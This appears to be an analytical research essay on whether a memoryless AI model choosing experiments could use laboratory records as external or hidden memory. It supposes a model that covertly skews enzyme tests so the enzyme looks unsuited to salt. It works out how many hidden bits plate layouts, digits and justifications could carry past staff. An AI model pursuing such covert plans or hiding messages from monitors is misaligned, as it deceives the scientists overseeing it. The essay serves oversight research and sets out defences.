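# Experimental records as external memory for a memoryless model

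## What does it mean for a model that chooses experiments to have no memory?

A memoryless model is an AI model that has frozen weights and whose output depends only on the current query. Some proposals for using AI safely in science rely partly on this property, because pursuing a goal over weeks requires a record of the goal and of progress toward it, and a memoryless model cannot store one internally.

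A laboratory's records can serve as memory for a model that has none of its own. A model that proposes experiments needs the results of earlier ones, or its proposals would be little better than guesses. Because the same model chose those earlier experiments, the records contain its own past output. The information they carry forward may be open for anyone to read, or the model may encode it in the details of its proposals without the staff noticing. No one has reported such a hidden channel in a working laboratory, and the evidence consists of theory and experiments on language models in other settings.

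### Frozen weights and fresh instances

Weights are the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts. After training, the developer freezes them, so the model handles every query with the same weights. Any information specific to the task has to be in the context, which is the text or other input that makes up the query. The intermediate calculations disappear once the model finishes its answer.

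*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) distinguishes three layers of memory in deployed systems: the weights, which hold a lossy compression of the training data; the context; and external memory, such as logs, profiles and document indices, from which software inserts selected pieces into prompts. On this account, "stateless" means only that the weights stay fixed during use, so the product around a stateless model can still retain a great deal of information.

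Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, reach a similar view of agents built from language models. They argue that adding the conversation history to a prompt leaves the underlying model stateless, because the prompt merely carries earlier text forward. Any appearance of continuity then depends on how someone curates, summarises or appends that text. They also point out that language models are stochastic, meaning that they sample each piece of output from a probability distribution, so the same query can produce different answers. A model that samples can still be memoryless, because the randomness carries no information about earlier queries.

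### One round of the loop

Suppose a laboratory wants to find the temperature, acidity, salt level and concentration of starting material at which an enzyme, a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction, works fastest. A memoryless model picks the conditions to test. The staff run the tests in 96-well plates, plastic trays with 8 rows and 12 columns of wells that each serve as a separate test tube. Each plate tests 12 conditions with 8 replicates each, because single readings are noisy and eight of them give a usable average. The campaign runs for 20 rounds at one plate per round, so it covers at most 240 conditions and yields 1,920 readings.

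In round 7, for example, software assembles a query from a description of the task and the record, which is everything about past experiments that the laboratory stores and may show the model again. The record now covers six plates, with up to 72 conditions, 576 readings, accompanying notes, and metadata such as dates and file names. The model processes all this and returns a proposal with 12 new conditions, the wells each should occupy, and a few sentences of justification. After that, nothing remains of the model's computation except the proposal.

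People or robots then fill the plate, let the reaction run and measure each well. The 96 readings go into the record with the model's proposed design, the justification and any remarks from the staff. Round 8 starts with a fresh instance of the model, which has the same weights and no information about round 7 except the new entry.

The readings in that entry come from the enzyme, while the model supplied the list of conditions, their positions on the plate and the wording of the justification. The readings also exist only for conditions the model picked. The record is therefore an external memory in the sense that it holds information outside the model that the model's earlier outputs put there and its later outputs depend on.

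### The Scientist AI's rule and its research cycle

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a system called the Scientist AI, which would explain and predict without pursuing goals. Its world model generates theories to account for observed data, and its inference machine estimates the probability of a candidate answer Y given a question X.

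Their case against memory starts from an account of agency in which an AI poses the dangers that worry them only if it combines affordances (the range of actions open to it), goal-directedness and intelligence. They argue that goal-directedness requires a persistent state, since a system that has chosen one goal over another must keep track of that choice to pursue it. So they forbid persistent state, alongside several training safeguards. The Scientist AI's output depends only on the present query. Each call gets a "fresh instance", two identical calls give the same result, and any recurrent mechanism for reading a long input restarts with each query. This is stricter than what Perrier and Bennett describe in ordinary language models, where identical calls can give different results.

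Bengio and colleagues write that feeding the Scientist AI's outputs and new observations back into the next query could easily convert it into an agent, because it would then update its knowledge from call to call. They want to avoid this, at least for purely non-agentic uses. They also warn that a user might convert it inadvertently by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach some goal and then carrying out the answers.

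Bengio and colleagues also consider a less visible failure, in which training has produced a hidden agent inside the model. The agent could try to rebuild a persistent state from what it can infer "through the bits of the question X". A bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, and ten bits can single out one possibility among 1,024. A question that includes six plates of experimental data contains many thousands of bits, and in the enzyme campaign the model itself determined some of them. Their remedies concern how people word the query.

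A few pages later, the paper describes how the Scientist AI would help with research in a cycle that begins with observed data. The system forms competing theories to explain the data, then samples experiments that would help tell the theories apart. Humans perform or simulate those experiments, the new observations join the data set, and the cycle starts again.

The system favours experiments with a high information gain, which is the amount by which an experiment can be expected to reduce uncertainty about the theories. In standard notation, for an experiment *e* and a set of theories *T*,

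gain(*e*) = H(*T*) − E[H(*T* | outcome of *e*)],

where H is uncertainty in bits and E is the average over possible outcomes. Suppose the enzyme slows down at high temperature, and two explanations are equally probable: the protein unfolds, or the heat shifts the acidity of the solution. The uncertainty is one bit. A test at high temperature with the acidity corrected gains the full bit if the two theories predict different outcomes with certainty. If each theory gives its own outcome a probability of 90 per cent, the gain falls to about 0.53 bits, and if both predict the same outcome it is zero.

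Since no one can list and score all possible experiments, Bengio and colleagues would train a separate generator that samples experiments with a probability that rises with their information gain. To train it efficiently, they would first use synthetic cases to build an estimator of that gain. Each case combines a candidate experiment, a relevant theory drawn from the system's current beliefs, and an outcome drawn as if that theory were correct. The laboratory doesn't need to run any experiments until the generator is ready.

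The memory rule is in tension with the research cycle. The rule keeps the system's outputs and the resulting observations out of its later queries, but in the cycle, the system's outputs are experiments whose observations shape its next output. If the results enter the next query, the weights can stay frozen, but Bengio and colleagues give this arrangement as the recipe for an agent. If the results instead enter the training data of a new version, each version can be memoryless between its own queries, but results still accumulate across versions. When their passage on memory discusses experiments, it considers the danger that the AI might tamper with the sources of its information gain, but not the possibility that an ordinary, honest-looking experiment might carry a message to a later query.

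Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, state the rule formally and choose the training route. Their Predictor is stateless, meaning that it keeps no writable memory across queries, and observations made after deployment may enter only a larger dataset for a later training run. But the rule covers only the Predictor. When the system estimates the harm of releasing an answer, the information available may include a history of past queries. Bengio et al. also accept that the whole system can be agentic even if the Predictor is not, and their argument does not cover the safety of agentic scaffolds, meaning the code that calls the Predictor and acts on its answers. Software that runs a laboratory loop would be such a scaffold. It would probably use the query route, because retraining a large model after each of 20 plates is slow and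 expensive.

The nonprofit LawZero, which now develops the Scientist AI, announced that formal paper in July 2026 in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). Four months earlier, its researchers had published a non-technical overview, *The Scientist AI* (2026), which differs from the 2025 proposal on experiments. In it, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues write that the system neither performs experiments nor desires new understanding beyond what it can deduce from past data. If two theories fit all past observations equally well, the system averages over them and does not seek an experiment to decide between them.

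This seems to remove the conflict, since a system that never looks for informative experiments has no research cycle of its own, but a laboratory could still use its answers to choose experiments. It could ask the system how probable each outcome is under each theory, compute each experiment's information gain with a few lines of ordinary code, run the experiment with the highest gain and include the result in the next question. The code would formally choose the experiments, but the system's probabilities would guide those choices, and the research cycle would return. The system could convey far less through these probabilities than the model can in the enzyme campaign, where it writes the whole proposal.

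### Explicit and implicit memory

Salem, Paverd and Abdelnabi (2026), in *Position*, supply most of the vocabulary for what might happen inside such a loop. Explicit memory consists of mechanisms in the surrounding system that store information outside the model and return it as context, such as a conversation history or a searchable database. Implicit memory needs no such mechanism: the model encodes information in what it writes, and a later, separate interaction recovers that information when the text comes back as input. They call this return reingestion. In their standard example, a programmer has an assistant write some code and, days later, pastes it into a new session for revision, so the second session contains a product of the first even though nobody set up a memory.

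The literature also uses "memory" in other senses. *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026) uses "implicit memory" for the temporary activations that a model discards when it finishes computing. *The AI Hippocampus* (2026) uses it for knowledge in the weights, borrowing the term from psychology, where it means memories that people use unconsciously. Neither kind of memory carries anything from one round of experiments to the next.

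Salem and colleagues stress that reingestion is the one necessary condition for implicit memory, and they show that it is common in offices and on the web. A laboratory loop meets this condition by design, because the laboratory returns the model's earlier designs to it every round. The programmer's case has no official store, but the enzyme record is one, so the same document can hold both explicit and implicit memory. The acidity tested in round 7 and the resulting readings are explicit memory. If the model had also used the order of two conditions on the plate to mark which of two strategies it was following, that order would be one bit of implicit memory in the same entry.

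Salem and colleagues treat implicit memory as append-only, meaning that a model can add information but cannot reliably delete it. A later instance may receive an old output and cannot tell whether something was erased or had not yet been written. In the laboratory, a dated record with numbered rounds largely resolves this ambiguity and so eases the limit, because a later instance can see which entry is newest and treat it as replacing earlier ones.

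They separate induced implicit memory, which someone installs by prompting or further training, from organic implicit memory, which would arise without anyone intending it. They demonstrate the induced kind and do not claim that the organic kind occurs in today's models.

### Sender, receiver and watcher

Implicit memory that must escape notice is a form of steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with cryptography, which hides a message's content but not its existence. The usual illustration is the prisoners' problem, which Gustavus Simmons posed in 1984. Alice and Bob are in prison and want to plan an escape. The warden, Eve, reads their letters and will stop them if she sees anything suspicious, so Alice and Bob have to hide the plan in letters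 that look innocent.

Formally, Alice and Bob share a key. Alice uses the key, the secret message and the history of the channel to produce an innocent-looking text. Bob uses the key, that text and the same history to recover the message. Yan and colleagues explain that when a language model generates the texts, Alice and Bob commonly share the model too, and the prompt serves as the history.

In the laboratory loop, Alice is the model in round 7, Bob is the same model in round 12, and Eve is whoever reads the proposals and the record, whether staff or monitoring software. Alice and Bob don't need to agree on a code in advance, because they have identical weights and may well arrive at the same convention independently. They also have a shared history. Unless the laboratory has edited the record, Bob's copy contains everything Alice saw, and Bob can disregard the five entries added since.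 But Bob can't ask what Alice meant, because the round 7 computation ended when the proposal was complete.

Eve's position also changes, mostly in her favour. Simmons's warden reads letters that other people wrote, whereas the laboratory writes part of each record itself, because it supplies the readings, and decides what the next instance will see. It may also have the weights, or at least access to the same model, and can run it on the same record repeatedly. A code that depends only on the weights is then not secret in the way a prisoner's key is, although it may still be hard to find among everything else in a proposal.

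## Does a memoryless model need to hide anything to follow a plan?

A memoryless model that receives the complete record of a campaign can usually follow a long plan without hiding anything. Its weights are the same in every round, so it can produce the same plan each time, and the earlier designs and results show how much of the plan is done. Hiding information helps only when the plan depends on something that the record lacks and that a later instance can't work out again.

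Open memory is information in the record that any competent reader could find and use, such as the conditions tested, the readings and plain statements in the justifications. Hidden memory is information that the model has encoded in free choices so that other readers don't notice it. Free choices are features of a proposal that can vary without making the experiment noticeably worse. A plan that each instance works out afresh isn't stored in either way, because the record contains the evidence from which the model derives the plan but not the plan itself.

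### Rebuilding a plan from the record

Write e₁ for the experiment in round 1 and o₁ for its outcome, and so on. After *t* rounds, the complete record is

h_t = (e₁, o₁, e₂, o₂, …, e_t, o_t).

Now take an agent that does have internal memory. It starts in some fixed state m₀, updates that state after each round by a fixed rule *u*, and picks the next experiment by a fixed rule *c*:

m_t = u(m_{t−1}, e_t, o_t)  and  e_{t+1} = c(m_t).

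Because m₀ is fixed, m₁ depends only on round 1, m₂ only on rounds 1 and 2, and m_t only on h_t. Anyone who has the record and the two rules can therefore recompute the agent's memory by replaying the campaign from the start. If a model's weights implement that replay, the model behaves identically to the agent whatever the enzyme does, because both propose the same first experiment, which gives the same first entry, which leads to the same second experiment, and so on.

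This argument shows that a suitable fixed function exists, but not that any trained model computes it. Still, many plans are easy to resume. Suppose the enzyme plan varies temperature in rounds 1 to 5, acidity in rounds 6 to 10, salt in rounds 11 to 15 and starting material in rounds 16 to 20, holding the other factors at their best values so far. By round 7, the record contains five plates that vary temperature and one that varies acidity. The new instance can count the plates, find the best temperature and continue with acidity.

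*On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which the user asks a model to think of four numbers without revealing them, then to duplicate, move and remove numbers over many steps. If the model follows the steps correctly, the last number left equals one that it set aside earlier, whichever numbers it began with. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, got 4 of 150 trials right. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, got all 150 right. R1 had no stored numbers to recall, but it could choose some at the end and work through the listed steps.

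The same reasoning applies to plans the laboratory would not want. Suppose training gave the model a tendency to make the enzyme look unsuited to salty solutions. In each round, the model could pair high salt with temperatures at which the enzyme had already performed badly. The record shows which temperatures those are and which salty conditions still look promising, so each instance can continue the last one's work. Each plate might look reasonable by itself, and no instance would need to leave a message for the next.

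Bengio and colleagues consider persistent state necessary for pursuing a goal. Here, that state is split between the weights, which store the goal, and the record, which stores the progress toward it.

### Plans that involve chance

The replay argument assumes an agent that makes no random choices, but language models usually sample their output. A theorem that Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 extends the argument to random strategies. *Behavior strategies and Kuhn's Theorem* (Maschler, Solan and Zamir, 2013) distinguishes two ways to act at random in a game with several moves. A player with a mixed strategy draws a complete plan at the start and keeps to it, while a player with a behaviour strategy makes a separate draw at each decision, with probabilities that depend on what the player knows at that moment. Keeping to a plan drawn weeks ago seems to require memory, and a memoryless model can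 only make separate draws.

Kuhn's theorem removes much of this difference. *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (Foo and Schipper, 2025) gives the standard form, in which a game has perfect recall if and only if every mixed strategy has an equivalent behaviour strategy. Equivalent strategies reach every point in the game with the same probability. Perfect recall means that the player remembers all their past choices and everything they knew when making each one. In the laboratory, the record meets this condition if it includes every proposal in full and everything that earlier instances saw. A finite game tree can only approximate continuous choices such as temperature and acidity, but *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form* (2021) gives a version of the theorem that allows them.

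To build the behaviour strategy, take all the plans that would have led to the choices in the record, given the results. The probability of choosing experiment *e* next is

(total probability of those plans that choose *e* next) ÷ (total probability of those plans).

Suppose a model with memory picks one of three equally likely plans for the first two plates: heat then heat, heat then salt, or salt then salt. A memoryless model can match this by proposing a heat plate in round 1 with probability 2/3. If the record then shows a heat plate, two plans remain, so the model proposes heat or salt in round 2 with probability 1/2 each. The probability of heat then heat is 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, the same as if the model had picked a plan at the start and remembered it. The choice between the two remaining plans doesn't need to be recorded in round 1 because it makes no difference until round 2.

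The equivalence fails if the model can't see its earlier choices. Suppose the plan is to toss a fair coin and make both plates heat or both plates salt. Round 1's instance chooses heat with probability *p*. If round 2's instance can't see that choice, it chooses heat with some fixed probability *q*. The two plates match with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). This equals 1 only if *p* and *q* are both 0 or both 1, so the choice is no longer random. With fair draws in both rounds, half of campaigns would mix the two kinds of plate.

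An unrecorded draw can also matter when the record is complete, if several instances have to agree. In the example with three plans, the laboratory might follow a heat plate in round 1 with two simultaneous plates in round 2, sending a separate query for each. The plan requires both plates to be of the same kind, but the two instances read the same record, make separate draws and disagree half the time. They would agree if the first instance had stored its draw, openly or otherwise. Perfect recall fails here because neither instance can see what the other chose.

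*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test. The model hosts a game of Hangman, so it must choose a word and keep to it while a player guesses letters. After four turns, the researchers copied the conversation. In one copy they asked the model to reveal the word, and in the others they asked whether the word was a particular candidate that fitted the game so far. When the software discarded the models' reasoning after each turn, four open-weight models affirmed the revealed word, and no other, in 2 to 12 per cent of games. With the best form of private memory, a short note that the software returned to the model at each turn, the figure was 76 to 100 per cent.

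They also prove that an agent that sees only the public conversation can't both leave the secret undetermined and answer consistently with a fixed secret. The proof takes a conversation that fits two possible secrets and a question on which the two differ. The agent has the same information whichever secret is fixed, so it gives the same distribution of answers and must be wrong for one of them. The proof applies only when the agent could have chosen a different secret after the same conversation. A deterministic host that picks "jazz" every time it sees a particular opening will pick "jazz" again whenever it rereads that opening, so it can answer consistently without memory.

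### When the query leaves out part of the record

Laboratories may shorten records because long queries cost money and models can overlook details in them. Suppose each plate in the enzyme campaign holds a single temperature, and the plan is to step from 30 to 70 degrees and back down, repeating the temperatures to check whether the stock of enzyme has deteriorated. If the query includes only the latest plate, a plate at 50 degrees looks the same on the way up as on the way down, so the next instance has no basis for choosing between 55 and 45.

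To follow the plan, the model needs only one more bit of information, which is whether temperatures are rising or falling. If the query includes the justification for the latest plate, the model can write the direction there, which is open memory. If the laboratory leaves out the justification, the model could list the 12 conditions in one order on the way up and in another on the way down, which is hidden memory. If the laboratory also includes the previous plate in the query, the model needs neither.

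*Learning Policies with External Memory* (Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling, 1999) studies a task with the same structure. A cart has to drive from an unloading point to a loading point and back, but it can't see whether it is loaded, and the places in between look the same in both directions. No fixed rule from current observation to action works, because in those places the cart must go right on the way out and left on the way back. The paper gives the cart one bit of external memory, which the cart can set or clear and which is part of its next observation. The cart sets the bit at the unloading point and drives right while the bit is set. At the loading point it clears the bit and drives left. The paper points out that, with enough bits, the best memoryless policy makes the whole system behave optimally.

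The researchers also tested whether a learning algorithm would discover how to use the bit. On a version with five locations, two algorithms usually found the shortest route, which takes nine steps, within 1,000 trials. When they added a second loading point that led to a punishment, one algorithm still came close to the best route, but the other did not. So reinforcement learning can teach a memoryless policy to store information for later use, at least in a tiny world where the designer supplies the bit and the actions that change it. A laboratory record has no bit set aside for memory, and these experiments don't show whether training would push a large model to use its proposals as one.

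### Traces that nobody meant to leave

*Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) examines environments that offer no memory bits, only traces of past events. It defines an artifact as an observation that guarantees that a particular, different observation came earlier. In the paper's example, a reader who finds the corner of a page folded knows that she once saw it unfolded.

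Their Artifact Reduction Theorem concerns a history *H* with more than one observation and at least one artifact. It shows that a history *H′* with one observation fewer exists such that

I(O_{t+1}; H) = I(O_{t+1}; H′),

where O_{t+1} is the next observation and I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. To prove it, they delete the earlier observation that the artifact guarantees. Since the artifact already determines that observation, the deleted item adds zero bits to what remains. This step requires the artifact to fix when the earlier observation occurred as well as what it was.

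Suppose the laboratory dilutes a plate only when the previous plate's readings went off the detector's scale. The entry for a diluted plate then implies that the previous plate was off the scale, so a query that includes the diluted plate could leave that fact out. The latest entry carries information about an earlier round without the model having encoded anything.

Martin and colleagues trained agents to find a goal on a 13 × 13 grid. Each cell had a faint pattern of random pixels, and an agent saw at most the 3 × 3 block of cells around it. Agents earned one point for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. Only some versions of the grid had a visible path on the floor. The researchers measured an agent's capacity by the number of weights it could learn, and they concluded that an agent had moved memory into its environment if it did at least as well with a path as a larger agent did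 without one.

The table gives the average number of times the simplest agents, which compute a weighted sum of the pixels they see, reached the goal over 30 runs.

| Weights per action | No path | Shortest path visible | Fixed landmarks | Agent's own fading trail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 184 | 6,467 | 193 | 250 |
| 64 | 1,921 | 6,969 | 2,368 | 2,029 |
| 256 | 6,842 | 9,697 | 7,657 | 7,599 |
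| 400 | 6,434 | 9,272 | 7,475 | 7,639 |
| 576 | 7,784 | 9,514 | 8,509 | 8,085 |

An agent with 16 weights that could see the shortest path did more than three times as well as one with 64 weights and no path. But the researchers drew that path, so it contained information the agent had never had. The last column is closer to a laboratory record because the agent left the trail itself as it moved. An agent with 256 weights and its own trail did better than one with 400 weights and no path, which meets the researchers' criterion.

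This last result is weaker than it looks. Without a path, the agent with 400 weights did worse than the one with 256, so it was an easy baseline to beat. Fixed landmarks, which hold no trace of the agent's past, also helped the 256-weight agent about as much as its own trail did. Martin and colleagues count the benefit from landmarks as external memory too, but comparing scores can't show whether the agent is remembering or just recognising places more easily.

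Still, the agents received no reward for leaving or following trails. If they did come to depend on their own traces, it was a side effect of learning to reach the goal. A model that learns to propose good experiments from records full of its own proposals could come to depend on those records in the same way, without writing anything that counts as a message.

### Calculations that are too long to repeat

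Working out a plan again takes effort, which can grow as the record gets longer. Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a guessing game in which the model thinks of an object and answers questions about its size, weight and other properties. A player who remembers the object makes one comparison per question, however long the game has lasted, while a player who doesn't has to find an answer that fits all the previous ones. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, first contradicted itself after about 75 questions on average and completed 250 questions without a contradiction in 13.5 per cent of games.

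Huang and colleagues attribute such failures mainly to the missing memory. But when they named the object in every query and supplied the correct rankings of all the objects, GPT-4o still contradicted itself in 145 of 200 games. Many of the failures must therefore have been ordinary mistakes, which newer models probably make less often.

In the enzyme campaign, suppose the model must find the best layout for the final plate among 10,000 candidates, but can compare only 1,000 before it must answer. It can use the round number to choose which thousand to examine, so ten instances can cover all the candidates. But unless they record their results, the eleventh instance can't identify the best layout. If each instance records the best layout's number so far, the next can compare that layout with a new thousand, and the search is complete after ten rounds. The model could put this number in its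 justification, where anyone can read it.

Storage of this kind can in principle extend a model's abilities without limit. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) starts from the fact that a deterministic language model with a bounded input is equivalent to a finite automaton, a device with a fixed number of internal states. It then connects a frozen model, Flan-U-PaLM 540B, to an external memory. In each cycle, software fetches a prompt from the memory, the model responds, and simple pattern-matching code copies values from the response into the memory, including which prompt comes next.

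Schuurmans wrote prompts that make this system imitate a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program on an unlimited tape. The chosen machine has 15 states and two symbols. The model responded correctly when Schuurmans tested it on each of the 29 cases that define the machine's behaviour. Since every longer computation consists of those cases, the system can carry out any algorithm if the memory is large enough.

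Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, describe the earlier result as weakened by its pattern-matching code, which does part of the computation. They removed that code and used the model's own output as memory, adding each response to the end of a long text that the model reads a piece at a time. With a single set of instructions, Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly applied all 2,027 rules of a universal system. This setup is closer to a laboratory loop, in which the model's output also returns as input.

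We can learn very little from these proofs about what a model does in ordinary use. Schuurmans reports that the behaviour was brittle, that some models failed and that he couldn't get reliable results from "if, then, else" instructions. Someone had to design the prompts, and the memory had to return every symbol exactly. His system also needs one query for each step of the machine, so 20 rounds of enzyme experiments would amount to 20 steps.

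Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) show in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* that even an untrained language model with random weights is computationally universal, once another network has learned to translate symbols into its inputs and back. They conclude that training makes a model easier to program but doesn't give it this power. Universality therefore isn't evidence that a model tends to use its records as a notebook, but it does mean that frozen weights by themselves don't limit what a model with a growing record can compute.

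### Plans that the staff must not see

Wanting to keep a plan secret doesn't alone give the model a reason to store it. Each instance uses the weights and the readings to derive the plan to make the enzyme look unsuited to salt, so the plan is already invisible in the record. Writing it down, even in code, would only add a risk of discovery.

Secrecy matters when the plan needs storage for one of the other reasons. Suppose the 10,000 candidates are ways of spreading the misleading salt tests over the remaining plates, and the model again needs several rounds to find the least suspicious one. If an instance wrote the best candidate's number in its justification, it would have to explain what the number was for. It could instead encode the number in the order of the conditions or the wording of its remarks. This would change only whether the staff can recognise the number, not how much information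 the model has to store.

### What defences against hidden messages can reach

Suppose that before adding anything to the record, the laboratory deletes the justifications, sorts the conditions by temperature and assigns the wells itself. If *s* denotes this cleaning, the next instance sees s(h) instead of the full record *h*. The model can still follow any strategy that uses no information from *h* beyond s(h), but no others.

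The cleaning would disrupt several of the plans above. The instance that sees only a plate at 50 degrees could no longer infer whether the temperatures were rising or falling. The two instances running side by side would again disagree half the time, and the search through 10,000 layouts would never combine its results. If the laboratory wants any of these plans to succeed, it can supply the missing fact in a labelled field that everyone can read.

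The salt plan would continue unchanged if cleaning left the conditions tested and their readings in the records. An honest model also needs this information to choose the next plate, so removing it would stop the plan only by making the model useless. Paraphrasing that preserves the scientific content also preserves everything the plan relies on. Detection fails because there is no message to detect.

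Shortening the record therefore removes evidence the model could use to rebuild a plan, but it also creates gaps that the model could fill by storing information covertly. A laboratory that shows the model only the latest plate has more reason to worry that the order of the conditions on that plate carries hidden information than one that shows it the full record.

To catch a plan that the model rebuilds each time, the staff have to examine its choices. They could compare its proposals with the experiments that ordinary code rates as most informative, or choose some of the salty conditions themselves. They could also give the model invented records in which salt clearly helps the enzyme and see whether it still pairs salt with bad temperatures. The model would not remember earlier tests, so the staff could repeat them as often as they liked.

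## Where could information sit in an experiment or a log, and how much of it?

A single proposal in the enzyme campaign has room for more than 400 bits of hidden information, an upper limit that comes from counting options. Most of that room is in details that don't affect the science, such as which well holds which replicate. Plans that depend on stored information need far less. Recording whether temperatures are rising or falling takes one bit, and identifying the best of 10,000 candidate layouts takes 14. How much of the room a model could use depends on noise, whether a later instance recognises the code, and how closely the staff look.

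### What a proposal can carry

This problem arose in computer security decades before language models. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could run someone else's program on private data without the program passing the data to the program's owner. Lampson started from the requirement that such a program "must be memoryless" between calls, then described other ways the data could escape. For example, the program could encode data in the bill for the service, which the owner has to receive. Restricting the form of bills would only reduce this leak to "a few bits or tens of bits".

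Lampson classed the bill as a legitimate channel, one the program is supposed to use. An experimental proposal is a legitimate channel too, because the laboratory can't run the campaign without it. The main difference is that Lampson's program leaks to its owner, whereas a memoryless model would be writing to a later instance of itself.

The choice of experiment can carry information whenever several experiments are about equally useful. If the laboratory would learn about as much from any of eight plates, the model can pick any one without giving anyone grounds to object, and the record has to show which one it picked.

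Incidental features of the design can still vary after the model has settled on the conditions. They include the plate layout, the order in which the proposal lists the conditions, and spare digits, such as the last two in a concentration of 2.437 where 2.4 would do.

The model also writes text and metadata, such as justifications, notes, labels and file names. Some research systems openly use model-written text as memory. *LabBook* (2026) describes an agent that, during a long series of experiments, keeps notes on which approaches it has tried, what it learned and which directions still look promising. The notes and the latest experiment go into the context for the next proposal. Anyone can read notes like these, but their wording could carry a second message.

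The model doesn't write the readings, but it influences them through the design. If it expects the enzyme to work at 50 degrees and fail at 80, it can make a high or a low reading likely. A hidden message *M* can affect the outcome *O* only by way of the design *E*, so a standard result called the data processing inequality applies:

I(M; O) ≤ I(M; E).

The readings can't contain more of the message than the design does, and they add nothing when the record contains both. They would matter if the laboratory removed parts of the design from the record but kept the readings.

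### Counting the options

The method for counting hidden bits has a precedent in arms control. In 1978 the United States was considering a protocol to let the Soviet Union verify how many Minuteman missiles stood in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) recounts that the messages needed digital signatures that the Soviet side could check and the American side couldn't forge, and that these signatures turned out to have room for hidden messages.

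*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) explains the simplest case. Each message has two valid encrypted forms, and an inspector who decrypts either one finds exactly the expected message. A receiver who knows both encryption keys can also tell which form the sender used, and so gains one extra bit. Simmons called this a subliminal channel. In two signature schemes of the time, a signed message was three times as long as the message itself. One third conveyed the message, one third protected against forgery, and the sender could fill the remaining third with hidden information.

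Two equally good experiments are like the two encrypted forms: the laboratory gets what it needs either way, and the choice between them can convey one bit. With *N* equally good options, the capacity of the choice is

log₂ N bits.

Eight near-tied plates therefore give 3 bits.

The layout gives far more. If all 96 samples on a plate were different, there would be 96! ways to arrange them, where 96! means 96 × 95 × … × 1. Swapping two replicates of the same condition changes nothing, so the count has to be divided by 8! for each of the 12 conditions:

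log₂(96! / (8!)¹²) ≈ 498.3 − 12 × 15.3 ≈ 315 bits.

If each of 12 concentrations has two spare digits, with 100 possible values per pair, those digits can hold 12 × log₂ 100, or about 80 bits. The order in which the concentrations are listed can hold log₂ 12!, or about 29 bits. Salem and colleagues put the typical capacity of hidden encodings in text at a few bits per sentence, so three sentences of justification might hold about 10 bits.

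| Where the information sits | Free choice in the enzyme campaign | Upper limit per round | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of experiment | 8 near-tied plates | 3 bits | The laboratory picks among near-tied plates itself |
| Order of the list | 12 conditions in any order | 29 bits | Sorting |
| Layout | 12 conditions, 8 replicates each, in 96 wells | 315 bits | Ordinary software assigns the wells |
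| Spare digits | 2 digits in each of 12 concentrations | 80 bits | Rounding |
| Text | 3 sentences of justification | about 10 bits | Deleting the text |

The total is about 440 bits per round. A later instance can read 19 of the 20 proposals, so the whole campaign could store about 8,300 bits, or one kilobyte, which is roughly a paragraph of plain text.

Some layouts are worse than others. For example, a good layout wouldn't put all eight replicates of one condition at the edge of a plate, where liquid may evaporate faster. Because capacity is the logarithm of the number of acceptable layouts, excluding bad ones reduces it surprisingly little. If only one layout in 1,000 were acceptable, the capacity would fall by 10 bits. If the laboratory required every row to contain each condition exactly once, there would still be (12!)⁸ layouts, enough to hold 231 bits.

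Habit limits capacity much more. Suppose the model ordinarily gives each condition its own column and orders the columns by temperature. It then has one normal layout, and any other would stand out. When some options are more usual than others, a model that wants its choices to look ordinary can convey on average at most

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ bits,

where pᵢ is the probability with which it would ordinarily pick option *i*. If it ordinarily picks one favourite among the eight plates half the time and the other seven equally often, the capacity is 2.4 bits instead of 3.

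Sokota, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2021) built a system on this principle in *Communicating via Markov Decision Processes*. A sender is given a message and plays a game, and a receiver works out the message by watching. The researchers first trained the sender to balance a high score against varied actions. They then matched messages to actions so that, averaged over all messages, each action kept its usual probability, which left the expected score unchanged. In Pong and a game about balancing a pole on a moving cart, the sender conveyed whole black-and-white images without error while scoring at or near the maximum.

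A model can therefore send hidden messages without doing worse at its task. However, Sokota and colleagues trained the sender to vary its actions and gave the receiver the same policy, so the two did not have to work out a code themselves.

### What noise does to the count

Between one round and the next, a robot may round a concentration, a technician may swap two columns, or software may reword a note. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, give the standard definition of capacity when there is noise. If *X* is what the sender puts in and *Y* is what the receiver gets, the capacity per use is the largest value of the mutual information

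H(X) − H(X | Y)

over all the frequencies with which the sender might use the different symbols.

The simplest noisy case is the binary symmetric channel, in which each bit flips with probability *p*. The sender does best to use 0 and 1 equally often, so the receiver's uncertainty before reading, H(X), is one bit. Afterwards the receiver is still unsure whether the bit flipped, which leaves H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). The capacity is therefore

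C = 1 − H(p).

At a 10 per cent error rate, each bit can reliably convey 0.53 bits of information. This falls to 0.12 at 30 per cent and zero at 50 per cent. If noise flipped the 80 bits hidden in the spare digits at these rates, they could reliably convey about 42, 9 and 0 bits respectively.

A sender has to add redundancy to get a message through noise. Lampson pointed out that a suitable code can make a noisy channel reliable as long as the program has any influence on it at all. The simplest code is repetition. If the model stores three copies of each bit and a later instance takes the majority, an error rate of 10 per cent falls to 2.8 per cent, but the message takes three times the space.

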